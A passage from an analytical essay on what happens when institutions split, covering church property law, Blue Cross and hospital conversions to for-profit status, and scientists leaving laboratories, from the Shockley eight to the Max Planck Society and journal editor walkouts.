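Justice Samuel Miller's opinion sorted such disputes by the terms on which a congregation held its property. If a donor had expressly dedicated a building to a particular doctrine, judges had to enforce the dedication, even against a majority. A congregation that received a chapel for Trinitarian worship, for example, could not vote to make it Unitarian. If an independent congregation held property for its general use, the ordinary rules of voluntary associations applied, and the building went to the majority or to whichever officers the members had put in charge. If the congregation belonged to a larger church with its own tribunals, judges had to accept the decision of the highest tribunal that had considered the matter. The Louisville congregation belonged to such a church, and the antislavery side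 won because the national General Assembly had recognized it.

Miller gave two main reasons for deferring to church tribunals. People who join a church governed by tribunals consent by implication to its government, and that consent would mean little if anyone who lost could appeal to a civil judge. Judges also know less about a church's law and faith than its own leaders do. Miller conceded that English courts did inquire into doctrine, but he thought this unsuited to a country whose law "knows no heresy". In discussing independent congregations, he warned that if judges examined members' religious opinions, "a very small minority" might turn out to be the only faithful followers of the founders. In 1904 the House of Lords found that a small minority had kept the founders' faith. Under Miller's approach the 643 would probably have won, unless the minority could show that the gifts had expressly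 required the disputed doctrines.

Deference favors whoever controls the top of the hierarchy. If proslavery members had controlled the General Assembly, the same reasoning would have given the Louisville building to Watson and Galt. Members who joined in the 1840s could hardly have consented in any detailed sense to what the Assembly would decide in the 1860s, and a congregation that has paid for its own building and kept its original beliefs can lose the building to a national body that has changed. In a secular organization, the equivalent of the highest tribunal is usually the board. A court applying the rule to the invented laboratory would confirm the owner's board in possession without asking whether the board had given up vaccines for skin cream.

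### Deeds and documents

By the 1960s, Georgia had a rule close to the English one. Courts treated a local church's property as held in trust for the national church, unless the national church had "substantially abandoned" the beliefs it held when the local church joined. The US Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1969 because it drew judges into religious controversies. Georgia's courts then began deciding these cases from legal documents alone.

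Their method reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jones v. Wolf* (1979). Members of the Vineville Presbyterian Church in Macon had voted 164 to 94 to leave their national denomination and join another. A commission appointed by the regional presbytery declared that the minority was the "true congregation". Under *Watson* that would probably have decided the case. Instead, the Georgia courts examined the deeds, the local church's charter, the state's laws on trusts and the national church's constitution. The deeds named the local church, whose members had paid for the property, and nothing in the documents created a trust for the denomination, so the state courts awarded the building to the majority.

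The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution permits states to use this approach, known as "neutral principles of law". Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that it relies on concepts of trust and property familiar to judges, and that churches can decide the outcome in advance by amending their documents. But the justices sent the case back because the Georgia courts had not explained why the majority represented a divided congregation. Blackmun wrote that a state could presume that the majority does, as long as the church's documents could override the presumption.

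Two earlier Georgia cases show how much the outcome can depend on drafting. When two Presbyterian congregations left their denomination, they kept their property because the denomination's constitution contained no trust clause. A Methodist congregation that left lost its building. Its deeds had no trust clause either, but the Methodists' national rule book provided for an implied trust if, among other things, a local church had accepted ministers appointed by the denomination. The approach may therefore still favor the hierarchy if its lawyers draft the rules carefully.

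Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, objected that the method excludes good evidence. The national Presbyterian rules gave the presbytery broad authority over its congregations, but in religious language rather than the language of property law, so a Georgia judge could disregard them. Powell thought that awarding the building to the faction that had lost within the church indirectly reversed the church's decision. Blackmun replied that Powell's rule would require judges to investigate who holds ultimate authority in a church, which is sometimes unclear. Both objections are sound. Neutral rules are more predictable than deference for people who planned ahead, but they are harsher on people who relied on shared understanding.

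These American limits on judging doctrine rest on the First Amendment's protection of religion, so they don't apply when a secular charity splits. Judges can then ask whether the charity's managers have abandoned its purpose, and an attorney general's lawsuit may require them to. Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI held its assets in charitable trust raised that kind of question. Miller's concern that judges lack expertise may still apply, since deciding whether a research program still serves a charter can take as much specialist knowledge as deciding a point of theology.

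### Redirecting the gift

A court may also be able to divide the property. Under the doctrine of cy-près (roughly "as near as possible" in old legal French), judges can apply a charity's property to a new charitable purpose close to the original one when the original has failed. Nineteenth-century English judges required the original purpose to be impossible or impractical to carry out, and they defined both terms narrowly. Parliament relaxed the test in 1960. Since then, judges have also been able to apply the doctrine when the original purposes no longer provide "a suitable and effective method of using the property", with regard to the spirit of the gift. The doctrine also matters when a charity sells or converts its business, as the nonprofit Blue Cross health insurers did in the United States.

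In *Varsani & Ors v Jesani & Ors* (1998), the Court of Appeal applied the relaxed test to a Hindu charity in London. Its founders had set it up in 1967 to promote the faith of Swaminarayan as their sect understood it. In 1985 the sect split over allegations of misconduct against its leader. Most members rejected the allegations and still recognized him as leader, while a minority held that he had lost his office. At the time, the charity owned temples in London and Bolton worth £540,000 and had an endowment of about £26,600.

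The rules described above conflict in this case. Two of the three trustees who held the property belonged to the minority, but the sect's governing committee had confirmed the leader in his office, which favored the majority. On fidelity, the trial judge found that both groups still held the essential beliefs of 1967 and that the founders had never considered the question that now divided them. He added that an English court could not settle that question in a way that would bind the believers. He therefore concluded that he could order a scheme for the charity's property without choosing between the groups.

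The minority objected that the purpose had not failed, because if one group still professed the original faith, the charity could serve that group. The attorney general largely agreed. He wanted the court to establish the precise purpose before altering anything, and he worried that donors would hesitate to give if judges were too willing to change the purposes of their gifts. The Court of Appeal upheld the power to make a scheme. The original purpose had assumed a united body of worshippers, and insisting on it after the split would have shut one group of sincere believers out of the charity.

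Division works best when both sides have kept the purpose and the property can be shared, as two temples and a bank balance can. Nobody can usefully split a rare collection of samples, and two half-sized laboratories may each be too small to develop a vaccine. The prospect of a share may also make people more willing to leave, since dissenters who would otherwise leave with nothing can hope for part of the endowment. Cy-près applies only to charitable property. If a business company abandons its founders' aims, a court has no charitable gift to redirect unless a charity owns some of the company's shares.

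## What happens to a charity's mission when its business becomes a company?

A charity's managers sometimes try to turn its business into a company. They may think that their hospital or insurance plan needs money from investors, who want a share of the profits, which a nonprofit is not allowed to pay them. US law permits the change, but the managers and investors are not supposed to keep what the charity was worth. A foundation receives that value and spends it on something close to the original purpose. The company then has the staff, customers and daily work, while the foundation has the charitable money.

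Such conversions have been common in American health care. Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, counts 16 states where a Blue Cross or Blue Shield health insurer became for-profit between 1991 and 2003. Several hundred nonprofit hospitals have also converted. Economists can therefore compare what these organizations did before and after the change, which is rarely possible when a church or a college splits.

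### The steps of a conversion

Suppose the invented vaccine laboratory is a charity and its board wants to turn it into a company. The board submits a plan to a state regulator, which is usually the insurance commissioner for an insurer and often the attorney general or a health agency for a hospital. Under the plan, a new company or an outside buyer takes over the laboratory's staff, contracts and equipment. An appraiser estimates what the business is worth, and the company or buyer pays that amount to a foundation in cash, shares or both. The regulator checks that the price is fair and that the foundation's purpose is close enough to the laboratory's original one, as the doctrine of cy-près requires.

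Most disputes are over the price. Suppose the laboratory is worth $300 million and the board's appraiser says $100 million. If a buyer pays the foundation $100 million in cash, the buyer gains $200 million that donors and taxpayers had meant for the poor. If the foundation instead receives all the shares in the new company, the low appraisal does much less harm, because the foundation can later sell the shares for whatever investors will pay. Competing bids can also correct a low estimate. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* describes how Anthem, a large insurer, first offered $100 million for Colorado's Blue Cross plan and raised its offer to $155 million when rivals appeared. Even that price was probably too low, because the plan had already agreed to pay Anthem large fees if it backed out, which discouraged other buyers.

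An appraiser also has to decide what counts as part of the business. When Premera Blue Cross proposed to convert in Washington and Alaska in 2002, it did not explain whether its valuation would include its trademark, goodwill, contracts with doctors and hospitals, or subscriber lists, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). Both states eventually rejected the proposal.

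The charity's negotiators may have reason to accept a low price, since they often expect to run the new company. The officials who review the deal may also disagree. An attorney general wants a large payment to the foundation, while an insurance commissioner may worry that the payment will leave the new insurer unable to pay claims.

### Blue Cross of California

Hospitals created the first Blue Cross plans around 1930 to secure a steady income during the Depression. States exempted the plans from taxes and some insurance rules, and in return expected them to cover people other insurers would not take at a reasonable price. By the 1980s, commercial insurers were competing hard for healthy customers. Sylvia Law, a Columbia law professor, told Governing that the Blues could not have competed "unless they became like the rest of the market". Congress ended their federal tax exemption from 1987,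 though many kept exemptions from state taxes.

Blue Cross of California, the state's largest health insurer, put most of its private business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint Health Networks. In February 1993 it sold about a fifth of WellPoint to the public for $517 million. California law required a nonprofit that became for-profit to give charity the equivalent of its full value over time, and about 25 companies had already done so. The rule did not apply because Blue Cross remained a nonprofit and kept the other four fifths of the shares. State regulators approved the restructuring without requiring any payment to charity.

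Lawmakers objected to the sale. Frank Hill, a Republican state senator, conceded that it was legal but said, "It just wasn't right." In August 1993 Blue Cross agreed to give $100 million to health programs, and in return the legislators dropped the parts of a bill that would have forced it to pay. The agreement, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* (1993), spread the money over 20 years at $5 million a year. At an interest rate of 7 percent, those payments were worth only about $53 million in 1993.

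In 1994 the state's Department of Corporations decided that the 1993 deal had failed to protect the charity's assets. Its commissioner, Gary Mendoza, rejected the $100 million figure and hired independent consultants to advise on the company's value and the design of the foundations. In September 1995 he approved a plan under which WellPoint would merge with a rival, Health Systems International, and Blue Cross would become for-profit. Two new charities would receive $1 billion in cash and shares worth about $2.3 billion.

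The merger collapsed that December after the two chief executives fell out over who would run the combined company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. Los Angeles clinics had been counting on the charities to cover county budget shortfalls. Mendoza announced that Blue Cross still owed the money and asked for a new plan. Two months later the companies proposed a financial restructuring without a merger partner, under which Blue Cross would devote its 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity. The conversion went through in 1996. Two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received over $3.2 billion in cash and shares, at least 32 times the 1993 offer.

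The law favored Mendoza, and the insurer also made political mistakes. According to Governing, it had insulted the legislator who was pressing for payment and annoyed the governor. Mendoza spent almost all of a three-year term on the case, and a less determined commissioner might well have taken the $100 million.

Officials in other states also approved deals too quickly. Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* lists four cases in which regulators at first let a Blue Cross plan convert or merge without any payment to charity.

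| State and year of the deal | First payment to charity | Who challenged the deal | Final payment to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1993 | None | State corporations department | Over $3.2 billion |
| Kentucky, 1993 | None | Attorney general | $45 million |
| Ohio, 1995 | None | Attorney general | $28 million |
| Georgia, 1996 | None | Nine consumer organizations | $70–80 million |

In each of these cases the foundation exists because somebody reopened a finished transaction. Nevada recovered much less. Its regulators, one of whom had worked for Blue Cross, did not value the local plan before a Colorado plan bought it in 1996, and the state received $1.5 million when the Colorado plan later converted. In New Jersey, the attorney general declared that the Blue Cross plan had charitable obligations. The plan sued, lost on appeal in 1997, and gave up the conversion, evidently because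 having to pay full value made for-profit status less attractive.

### Empire and CareFirst

Even when a charity's business is sold at full price, the money may not serve the charity's old purpose. When Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield of New York converted, the state legislature made the state the main beneficiary of the proceeds. *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* reports that the state used the money to subsidize health care institutions and "repay political obligations". According to the paper, conversion now made private nonprofits compete with government programs for new money.

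Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) argue that New York's legislature had no power to redirect the charitable funds. They cite several centuries of common law against legislatures doing so, a principle close to the one that protected Dartmouth College from New Hampshire in 1819. The New York attorney general defended the state rather than the public's interest in the charitable assets. Virginia also redirected charitable funds, on a smaller scale, when it put $175 million from its Blue Cross plan into the state's general fund to pay down debt.

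In March 2003, Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected CareFirst's request to become a for-profit company so that WellPoint could buy it for $1.37 billion. CareFirst, the Blue Cross plan for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., had 3.24 million members and had made a profit of $104 million in 2002. Independent valuations had put the company at $1.7 to $1.8 billion, according to the Maryland General Assembly, and the deal would have paid CareFirst's executives about $120 million.

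Besides criticizing the price, Larsen concluded that the board had "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company", in a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003). The preamble to a state law passed that year repeated the finding that directors and managers did not see their nonprofit mission as guiding the business. By this account, CareFirst still had its charter and nonprofit status but was already pursuing the purpose of a commercial insurer.

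Blocking the sale could not fix that, so the legislature passed a law aimed at CareFirst's leaders. It regulated executives' pay and required the company to replace 10 of its 12 Maryland directors. It also barred any conversion for five years. KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross* reports that a later settlement let CareFirst keep using the Blue Cross and Blue Shield trademark and required it to replace only five of the directors.

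### What the converted insurers did

Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied Blue Cross conversions to for-profit companies in 28 local markets across 11 states. She compared premiums for employers' health plans before and after each conversion with premiums in markets that had no conversion. The converted insurers and their rivals both raised premiums in markets where the converting insurer had a large market share.

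An earlier version of the study, a 2012 working paper by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, estimated the effect on premiums for fully insured plans, in which the insurer rather than the employer bears the cost of claims. Premiums rose by roughly 13 percent where the converting insurer had held more than about 20 percent of the market and stayed roughly the same where it had held less, according to a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *For- vs. not-for-profit insurers*. The working paper found no significant effect on average premiums across all markets.

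The two results are compatible because the average mixes markets in which prices rose with markets in which they did not. In the figures for 47 states in the online appendix to Dafny's article, the premium index averaged about 190. After a conversion, it rose by about 18 points in the high-share markets and fell by about 4 in the low-share markets, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated change across all markets was under 2 points, also indistinguishable from zero. The high-share estimate stayed between 16 and 20 points whichever of the 11 states was left out.

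Competition explains the pattern. If an insurer with 5 percent of a market raises its price, it loses customers to rivals, whether or not it is a charity. An insurer with 40 percent can raise its price and expect some rivals to follow. The Blue plans held back from using that power as nonprofits but used it once they became companies, so their charitable purpose affected prices only where a plan was large enough to choose its price.

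A higher price could reflect better insurance, so Dafny estimated how attractive employees found each plan after allowing for its price and other features. She found no sign that quality improved after conversion. The estimates suggested a small decline but were too imprecise to establish one. Rivals, most of which had made no comparable changes, raised their prices by almost as much as the converted plans.

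Hall and Conover (2003), in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions*, had reached a milder conclusion after surveying the full range of effects on health policy. They found little evidence that converted plans raised rates faster than medical costs were rising, or sharply changed whom they would insure. The most visible change was that the plans bargained harder for discounts from doctors and hospitals. Hall and Conover concluded that conversions had not so far seriously harmed affordability or access at the state level, but warned that another state's experience might differ.

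By Lieber's dates, 11 of the 16 conversions took effect in 2001 or later, so a survey published in 2003 could observe only the first year or two of those conversions. In Dafny's high-share markets, the premium index was about 4 points higher in the year of conversion, 10 the next year, 15 the year after, and 23, or about 12 percent of the average, from the third year on. Statewide figures can also obscure such increases because they combine markets that the insurer dominated with markets where it was small.

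Lieber used national survey data on people aged 22 to 64 to compare insurance coverage in the 16 states that had conversions with coverage in other states, before and after the conversions. Five years after a conversion, the share of people with any coverage was 1.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. That is a 9 percent reduction in the uninsured, or about a million more people covered. States where regulators had blocked a conversion saw no such gain, which makes it less likely that insurers had chosen to convert where coverage was about to grow.

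This result favors conversion, but only people in good health without disabilities gained, and only in markets where insurers could charge sick people more or turn them away. Lieber infers that the Blue plans had covered riskier customers as nonprofits than they did as companies. Dafny's evidence also supports this inference. In the conclusions reprinted in PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*, a post by a physicians' group that campaigns for public insurance, she notes that rivals' medical spending rose after conversions. That would happen if the converted plans were avoiding sick customers, who then went to rivals.

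Whether conversion hurt Blue Cross's mission depends on how one defines that mission. Conversion may have helped if the purpose was to get as many people insured as possible, but it probably hurt if the purpose was to insure the people no other insurer wanted, which is what the states had asked for in exchange for the tax breaks.

### What the converted hospitals did

The effect of conversion is harder to isolate for hospitals, because nonprofits often convert as a last resort after years of losses. A decline afterwards may only continue an earlier one, and an improvement may come from new money or better managers rather than from the change in purpose.

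In 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a study in JAMA, a medical journal, of Medicare patients at 237 hospitals that had converted to for-profit status and 631 similar hospitals that had not. HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reports that the converted hospitals improved their financial margins more, but showed no difference in death rates or in how often they followed recommended care. Their share of poor or minority patients did not change either. Jha told the Harvard Gazette, in *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), that ownership status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

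Research on earlier hospital conversions was less reassuring. Studies of the 1990s generally found higher margins and higher mortality, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*. Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* found no effect on deaths in the hospital but more complications from pneumonia, and cited other work that found more deaths after discharge.

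Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, followed a larger sample of 5,064 hospitals that began as nonprofit or government-run, 509 of which became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. To separate the effect of converting from the troubles that lead hospitals to convert, they used state laws that make conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. Hospitals in states with stricter laws converted less often. If the laws affect hospitals only through conversion, any later differences in behavior that track the laws result from conversion. They tested this assumption in several ways and found, for instance, that the laws had no effect on hospitals moving from for-profit to nonprofit status.

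Converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and employed fewer social workers. They performed more profitable surgery. Patients reported lower satisfaction, and emergency visits rose at nonprofit hospitals nearby. Business graduates also replaced doctors on the converted hospitals' boards.

These findings and the JAMA study conflict less than they seem to. Joynt and her colleagues mostly studied how well converted hospitals treated the Medicare patients they admitted, while Herpfer and colleagues studied which services the hospitals offered and to whom. A hospital can treat heart attacks as well as before while running a smaller emergency room. For a charity founded to care for anyone who came, the smaller emergency room matters more to the mission. The JAMA study's finding on poor and minority patients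 does point the other way, but it comes from a sample of Medicare patients, whose hospital bills almost always get paid.

Herpfer and colleagues found that the converted hospitals did not become more profitable overall, because they paid more tax and received less public support. This suggests that the public had been getting roughly as much community service from nonprofit hospitals as it paid for through tax exemptions and subsidies. The researchers conclude that the tax rules had helped keep nonprofits to their mission, since a hospital must provide such services to stay exempt.

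Conversion also tends to replace the people in charge. Of the hospitals that converted, 57 percent had been independent beforehand and 17 percent still were afterwards. Most of the rest joined larger chains, so new managers, as well as the new legal form, may contribute to a change in behavior.

### Whether the mission is in the money

Under the legal theory of conversion, a charity's mission can be transferred with its money, and there is considerable evidence for that view. By the time Governing described them, the two California foundations had endowments of more than $4 billion and had given over $600 million to clinics and other health care providers. Both still operate after about thirty years. If Blue Cross of California had legally remained a nonprofit but kept competing for healthy customers, as many Blues did, the public might have gotten little from it beyond the charter. Larsen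 described CareFirst's board as nonprofit in form but lacking the mission. Transferring the value of such an organization to new trustees can restore its purpose.

The sums are small compared with the business, however. A foundation with a $3.2 billion endowment that spends 5 percent of it a year, about the legal minimum for most private foundations in the US, would spend $160 million a year. WellPoint's revenue in 1992 was $2.2 billion. In *Foundation*, Sullivan, a Los Angeles business reporter, paraphrases the heads of the two new foundations as calling their $3 billion "barely a drop in the bucket". But revenue overstates what the charity gave away, since members paid for most of their own care. The charitable part was what Blue Cross lost by covering people whom other insurers refused. If that loss had shrunk to less than $160 million a year, the foundations could do more good with the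 money than the insurer was doing.

Making grants with that money is still a different activity from running an insurer or a hospital. In its first year, the California HealthCare Foundation authorized $35 million in grants and programs, including up to $15 million to improve care for elderly people with special needs in managed care plans, according to Relias Media's *New CA foundation authorized $35 million in program grants*. An elderly patient may benefit from this, but a diabetic whom the converted insurer turns down gets nothing unless the foundation pays someone else to insure her, and grants can't oblige an insurer to accept her. A grant also can't easily reopen an emergency room after the staff have left.

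Foundations also tend to have broad purposes. The California Endowment describes its work as making the state "a healthier place for all", which would cover nearly any health program its trustees chose. Wisconsin's Blue Cross money went to the state's two largest medical schools. Both are defensible uses of health money, but neither the endowment nor the schools were set up for the same purpose as Blue Cross.

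The money from a conversion can serve a charity's mission well if the business had become like its competitors, because the public then loses little by giving it up. It is a poor substitute if the charity was doing work that competitors would not do. Evidence from Dafny, Lieber, and Herpfer and colleagues suggests that many of these nonprofits were still doing some of that work, by holding prices down in markets they dominated, covering sicker people or keeping emergency rooms open.

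Paying the foundation in shares protects it against a low appraisal but also gives it a stake in the company's profits. WellPoint's share price had roughly tripled by the time Governing wrote, and a foundation that still held the shares would have had more to give away partly because the company was charging more or paying out less. The shares may not come with a say in how the company earns those profits. The California Wellness Foundation, created by another insurer's conversion, was the largest shareholder in Health Systems International when the merger with WellPoint failed, but its shares had no votes. The foundation's representative, a former state attorney general, could only tell reporters that the public was the main loser. OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization also paid a foundation in shares but left it with the power to appoint the company's board.

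## When scientists leave an institution, does its work go with them?

A conversion usually leaves most of the staff in place, but when scientists quit or lose their posts, the institution keeps only its buildings, instruments and name. Economists have estimated how much of the work goes with the scientists by comparing institutions that lost scientists to war or accidents with others that lost laboratories.

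### Dismissals and bombs

Ordinary departures are poor evidence because strong scientists often leave departments that are already declining. Strong departments also attract both the best people and the most money for equipment, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing scientists from the effect of losing equipment. Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) therefore compares the Nazi purge of the universities with the Allied bombing of their buildings, since neither had much to do with how well a department was doing.

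In April 1933 the new German government passed a law removing Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university teachers, and in 1938 it extended the law to Austria. An early draft of the study, Waldinger (2012), *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, puts the losses by 1940 at about 15 percent of physicists, 14 percent of chemists and 19 percent of mathematicians. The losses were very uneven, and Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians but no physicists. The bombing was just as uneven. British crews flew mostly at night, when they could not aim well, and from late 1940 they often targeted city centers, so they destroyed some science departments completely and missed others.

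Waldinger listed every scientist in the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments of German and Austrian universities at seven dates between 1926 and 1980 and counted their papers in leading journals. He compared each department with its own past and with departments that had lost fewer people or buildings.

A department that lost 10 percent of its scientists produced about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies) less than it otherwise would have, and it had still not caught up in 1980. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961. By 1970, in some versions of the analysis, they were slightly ahead of the others, perhaps because reconstruction had given them newer equipment.

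When a department lost a scientist from the top 5 percent, its long-run output fell by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for the loss of any scientist. Waldinger attributes much of this to hiring. Successful scientists attract other successful scientists, so a department that lost its stars made weaker appointments for decades. This is Schneider's cycle of attraction and selection, based on talent rather than personality. Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in top journals by 9,576 papers by 1980, or about a third. The dismissed scientists' own papers came to only 1,181.

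The purge differed from a walkout in ways that probably exaggerate the gap between the effects of losing people and losing buildings. German universities had to replace their lost scientists under a dictatorship that barred or repelled many of the best candidates, so an owner who can hire anyone might recover faster. The bombed departments also got new buildings after the war, while an organization whose assets stay with somebody else has to find its own money to replace them.

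The dismissed scientists did not leave as a team. Most emigrated, and most of those found university posts abroad, chiefly in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland. They took their research with them, but no group in exile carried on the work of the old Göttingen department.

### Fires and floods

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied events that damaged laboratories but left the scientists unharmed. They searched news archives and incident reports for fires, floods, technical failures and attacks by activists at research institutions between 1980 and 2012. After excluding events that caused casualties or resulted from scientists' carelessness, they had 102 events with good enough records, which had damaged the laboratories of 244 lab heads. They matched each lab head with a scientist elsewhere who had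 a similar field, seniority and publication record, and followed both for up to 20 years.

The affected scientists later published about 16 percent fewer papers than their counterparts, or 0.62 fewer a year, and the gap did not close. There was no decline among lab heads in the same departments whose own rooms were undamaged, or among those who lost less than $100,000 worth of property.

The effect also depended on what they had lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment and material "specialized" if scientists made it themselves for a particular line of research, such as a home-built instrument or a breeding line of flies. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, one scientist said that the genetic strains it destroyed had taken 14 years to develop. Lab heads who lost things of this kind saw their output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fall by roughly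 24 percent with no recovery. Those who lost only things they could buy produced less for a couple of years and then nearly caught up. Among heads of the oldest laboratories who lost only standard equipment, output rose by well over a third, apparently because insurance or the university had paid for new machines.

This part of the study is less certain than the overall result because laboratories with a lot of home-made equipment differ in other ways from those without it, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler say they cannot rule out such differences. They also explain that their answer does not contradict Waldinger's, because a department can recover by renovating and recruiting even if the professor whose collection burned never does.

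Expensive machines still matter to scientists who leave. A machine counted as generic if a scientist could buy it, whatever the price and however few firms sold it, and losing one did little lasting harm because somebody usually paid for another. Scientists who leave can't count on that. In a field that runs on expensive equipment, they first have to find a backer, and no backer can buy them what they or their colleagues had made over the years and had to leave behind. In the invented vaccine laboratory, the freezers are generic and the samples specialized. An AI company's chips are like the freezers, though far more expensive, and its trained models and internal software are more like the samples. Anthropic's founders had to replace the chips as well as the models and software.

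Neither study measures purpose. If a chemistry department had switched from medicines to explosives in 1936 and published as many papers as before, Waldinger's data would show no change. Baruffaldi and Gaessler come a little closer because they also tracked the keywords on each scientist's papers. Lab heads who lost specialized equipment then used about 5 percentage points more new keywords than their counterparts, which suggests that the old equipment had kept them on their old subjects. But a scientist can change subjects and still be trying to cure the same disease, so finding out what happens to an aim requires looking at particular splits.

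### The eight who left Shockley

In 1956, the year he shared the Nobel Prize in physics for work on the transistor, William Shockley opened the Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in Mountain View, California. Arnold Beckman, who admired him, funded it through his company, Beckman Instruments. Shockley recruited young physicists, chemists and engineers to make transistors from silicon, when most of the industry used germanium. He soon moved much of the effort to a device of his own, the four-layer diode, which was very hard to manufacture. He also distrusted his staff and wanted to give them lie-detector tests after a secretary cut her hand. Several of them asked Beckman to replace Shockley. Beckman wavered and then backed him, and in September 1957 eight of them resigned together.

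They took no equipment, but they kept the skills they had brought or learned and the habit of working together. Their most important skill was diffusion, which gives silicon its electrical properties by baking it in the vapor of another element. At first they wanted an existing company to hire all eight. Arthur Rock, a young New York banker, persuaded them to start their own company instead. He tried about thirty companies before Fairchild Camera and Instrument agreed to lend some $1.4 million in return for an option to buy them out.

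The eight carried on the project for which Shockley had hired them, though they did not claim to be the real Shockley laboratory. Shockley kept the building and the name but pursued a different project. Fairchild Semiconductor sold its first silicon transistors to IBM in 1958. By the end of 1959 its founders had devised the planar process, which protects a chip's surface with a layer of oxide, and a practical design for the integrated circuit. Shockley hired replacements but never made a commercial success of the diode. Beckman sold the laboratory in 1960, and a later owner closed it in 1968.

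Losing their home-made equipment hurt the eight less than the laboratory-disaster results would suggest. They had to rebuild their furnaces, crystal growers and cameras, but the originals were less than two years old, and everyone who knew how to make them had come along. A team that leaves in its twentieth year gives up much more. Fairchild is also a poor guide to how often such walkouts succeed, because it is famous for having succeeded, and failed walkouts have left few records.

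Fairchild then lost its own people. In 1959 its parent company, on the other side of the country, used its option, which made the eight rich but turned them back into employees. Several left in 1961 to start another semiconductor firm. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left in 1968 to found Intel, and by the end of 1969 none of the eight remained. Fairchild still had its factories and patents, but it had lost its lead. By then many companies were doing the work, and none was its sole successor.

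### From the Kaiser Wilhelm Society to the Max Planck Society

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society had run Germany's leading research institutes outside the universities since 1911. It tended to build an institute around one outstanding scientist and leave that person free to choose the research, a policy later called the Harnack principle after the society's first president. Under the Nazis, the society dismissed its Jewish staff, and several of its institutes worked on weapons. Its anthropology institute received human specimens from Auschwitz, where Josef Mengele, a former student of the institute's director, was a camp doctor.

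The society split in 1945 because the Allies had divided the country, not because scientists walked out. In the last years of the war, many institutes had moved from Berlin to small towns in the south and west, taking staff and much of their equipment, and the administration had moved to Göttingen, in the British zone. Max Planck, then 87, became acting president there, and Otto Hahn, who had shared in the discovery of nuclear fission, followed him in 1946. The new city government in Berlin had put the chemist Robert Havemann in charge. Havemann was a Communist whom the Nazis had sentenced to death, so he had a much better political record than most directors, but most of the institutes were no longer in Berlin.

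American officials wanted to abolish the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. British officers were more willing to let it continue under another name, and in September 1946 its scientists founded the Max Planck Society in the British zone. They founded it again in Göttingen in February 1948 to include the American zone. The new society had the old one's institutes and directors, a similar constitution and the Harnack principle of building institutes around leading scientists. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society existed only as a legal entity until 1960. Most of the institutes that had stayed in West Berlin joined the new society in 1953, and the large site at Buch, in the Soviet sector, went to the East German academy of sciences.

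The tests of authority and capacity are easy to apply here, because the occupying powers decided who could act for German science, and Göttingen had both the scientists and much of the equipment. Identity is harder to judge, because the founders presented the Max Planck Society to the Allies as a new organization and to scientists and donors as the heir to a great tradition. The society also invited some of the people its predecessor had expelled to become foreign members. The physicist Lise Meitner, who had fled in 1938, accepted. Albert Einstein refused because of what German scholars had done under Hitler. Although the society had taken on its predecessor's reputation in 1948, it did not commission a full history of that predecessor under the Nazis until the late 1990s, and its president did not apologize to survivors of the medical experiments until 2001.

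### Editors who resign together

People and assets are more clearly separated at academic journals than at laboratories. A publisher often owns the title and the back issues, while scholars who do not work for the publisher choose and review the papers. If the editors leave, the publisher keeps the name and the archive but loses nearly everyone who knew how to run the journal.

In October 2001, forty editors and board members of *Machine Learning*, a journal owned by the publisher Kluwer, resigned in an open letter. They objected that subscription charges kept research from people who could use it. Many of them already supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which had started the year before, put its papers online for free and let authors keep their copyright. The forty took their names and their willingness to review papers with them, and asked colleagues to submit to the new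 journal. Both journals still publish and remain leading ones in the field, so the new journal succeeded without replacing the old one.

The editors of *Lingua*, a linguistics journal owned by Elsevier, went further and claimed to be taking the journal itself. Johan Rooryck, its executive editor, recalls in *Lingua to Glossa* that in October 2015 the journal ranked third in its subject on Google Scholar's measure of recent citations. After Elsevier turned down the editors' request for open access on their terms, all 6 editors and all 31 board members resigned and founded *Glossa*, which outside funders supported so that authors would not have to pay.

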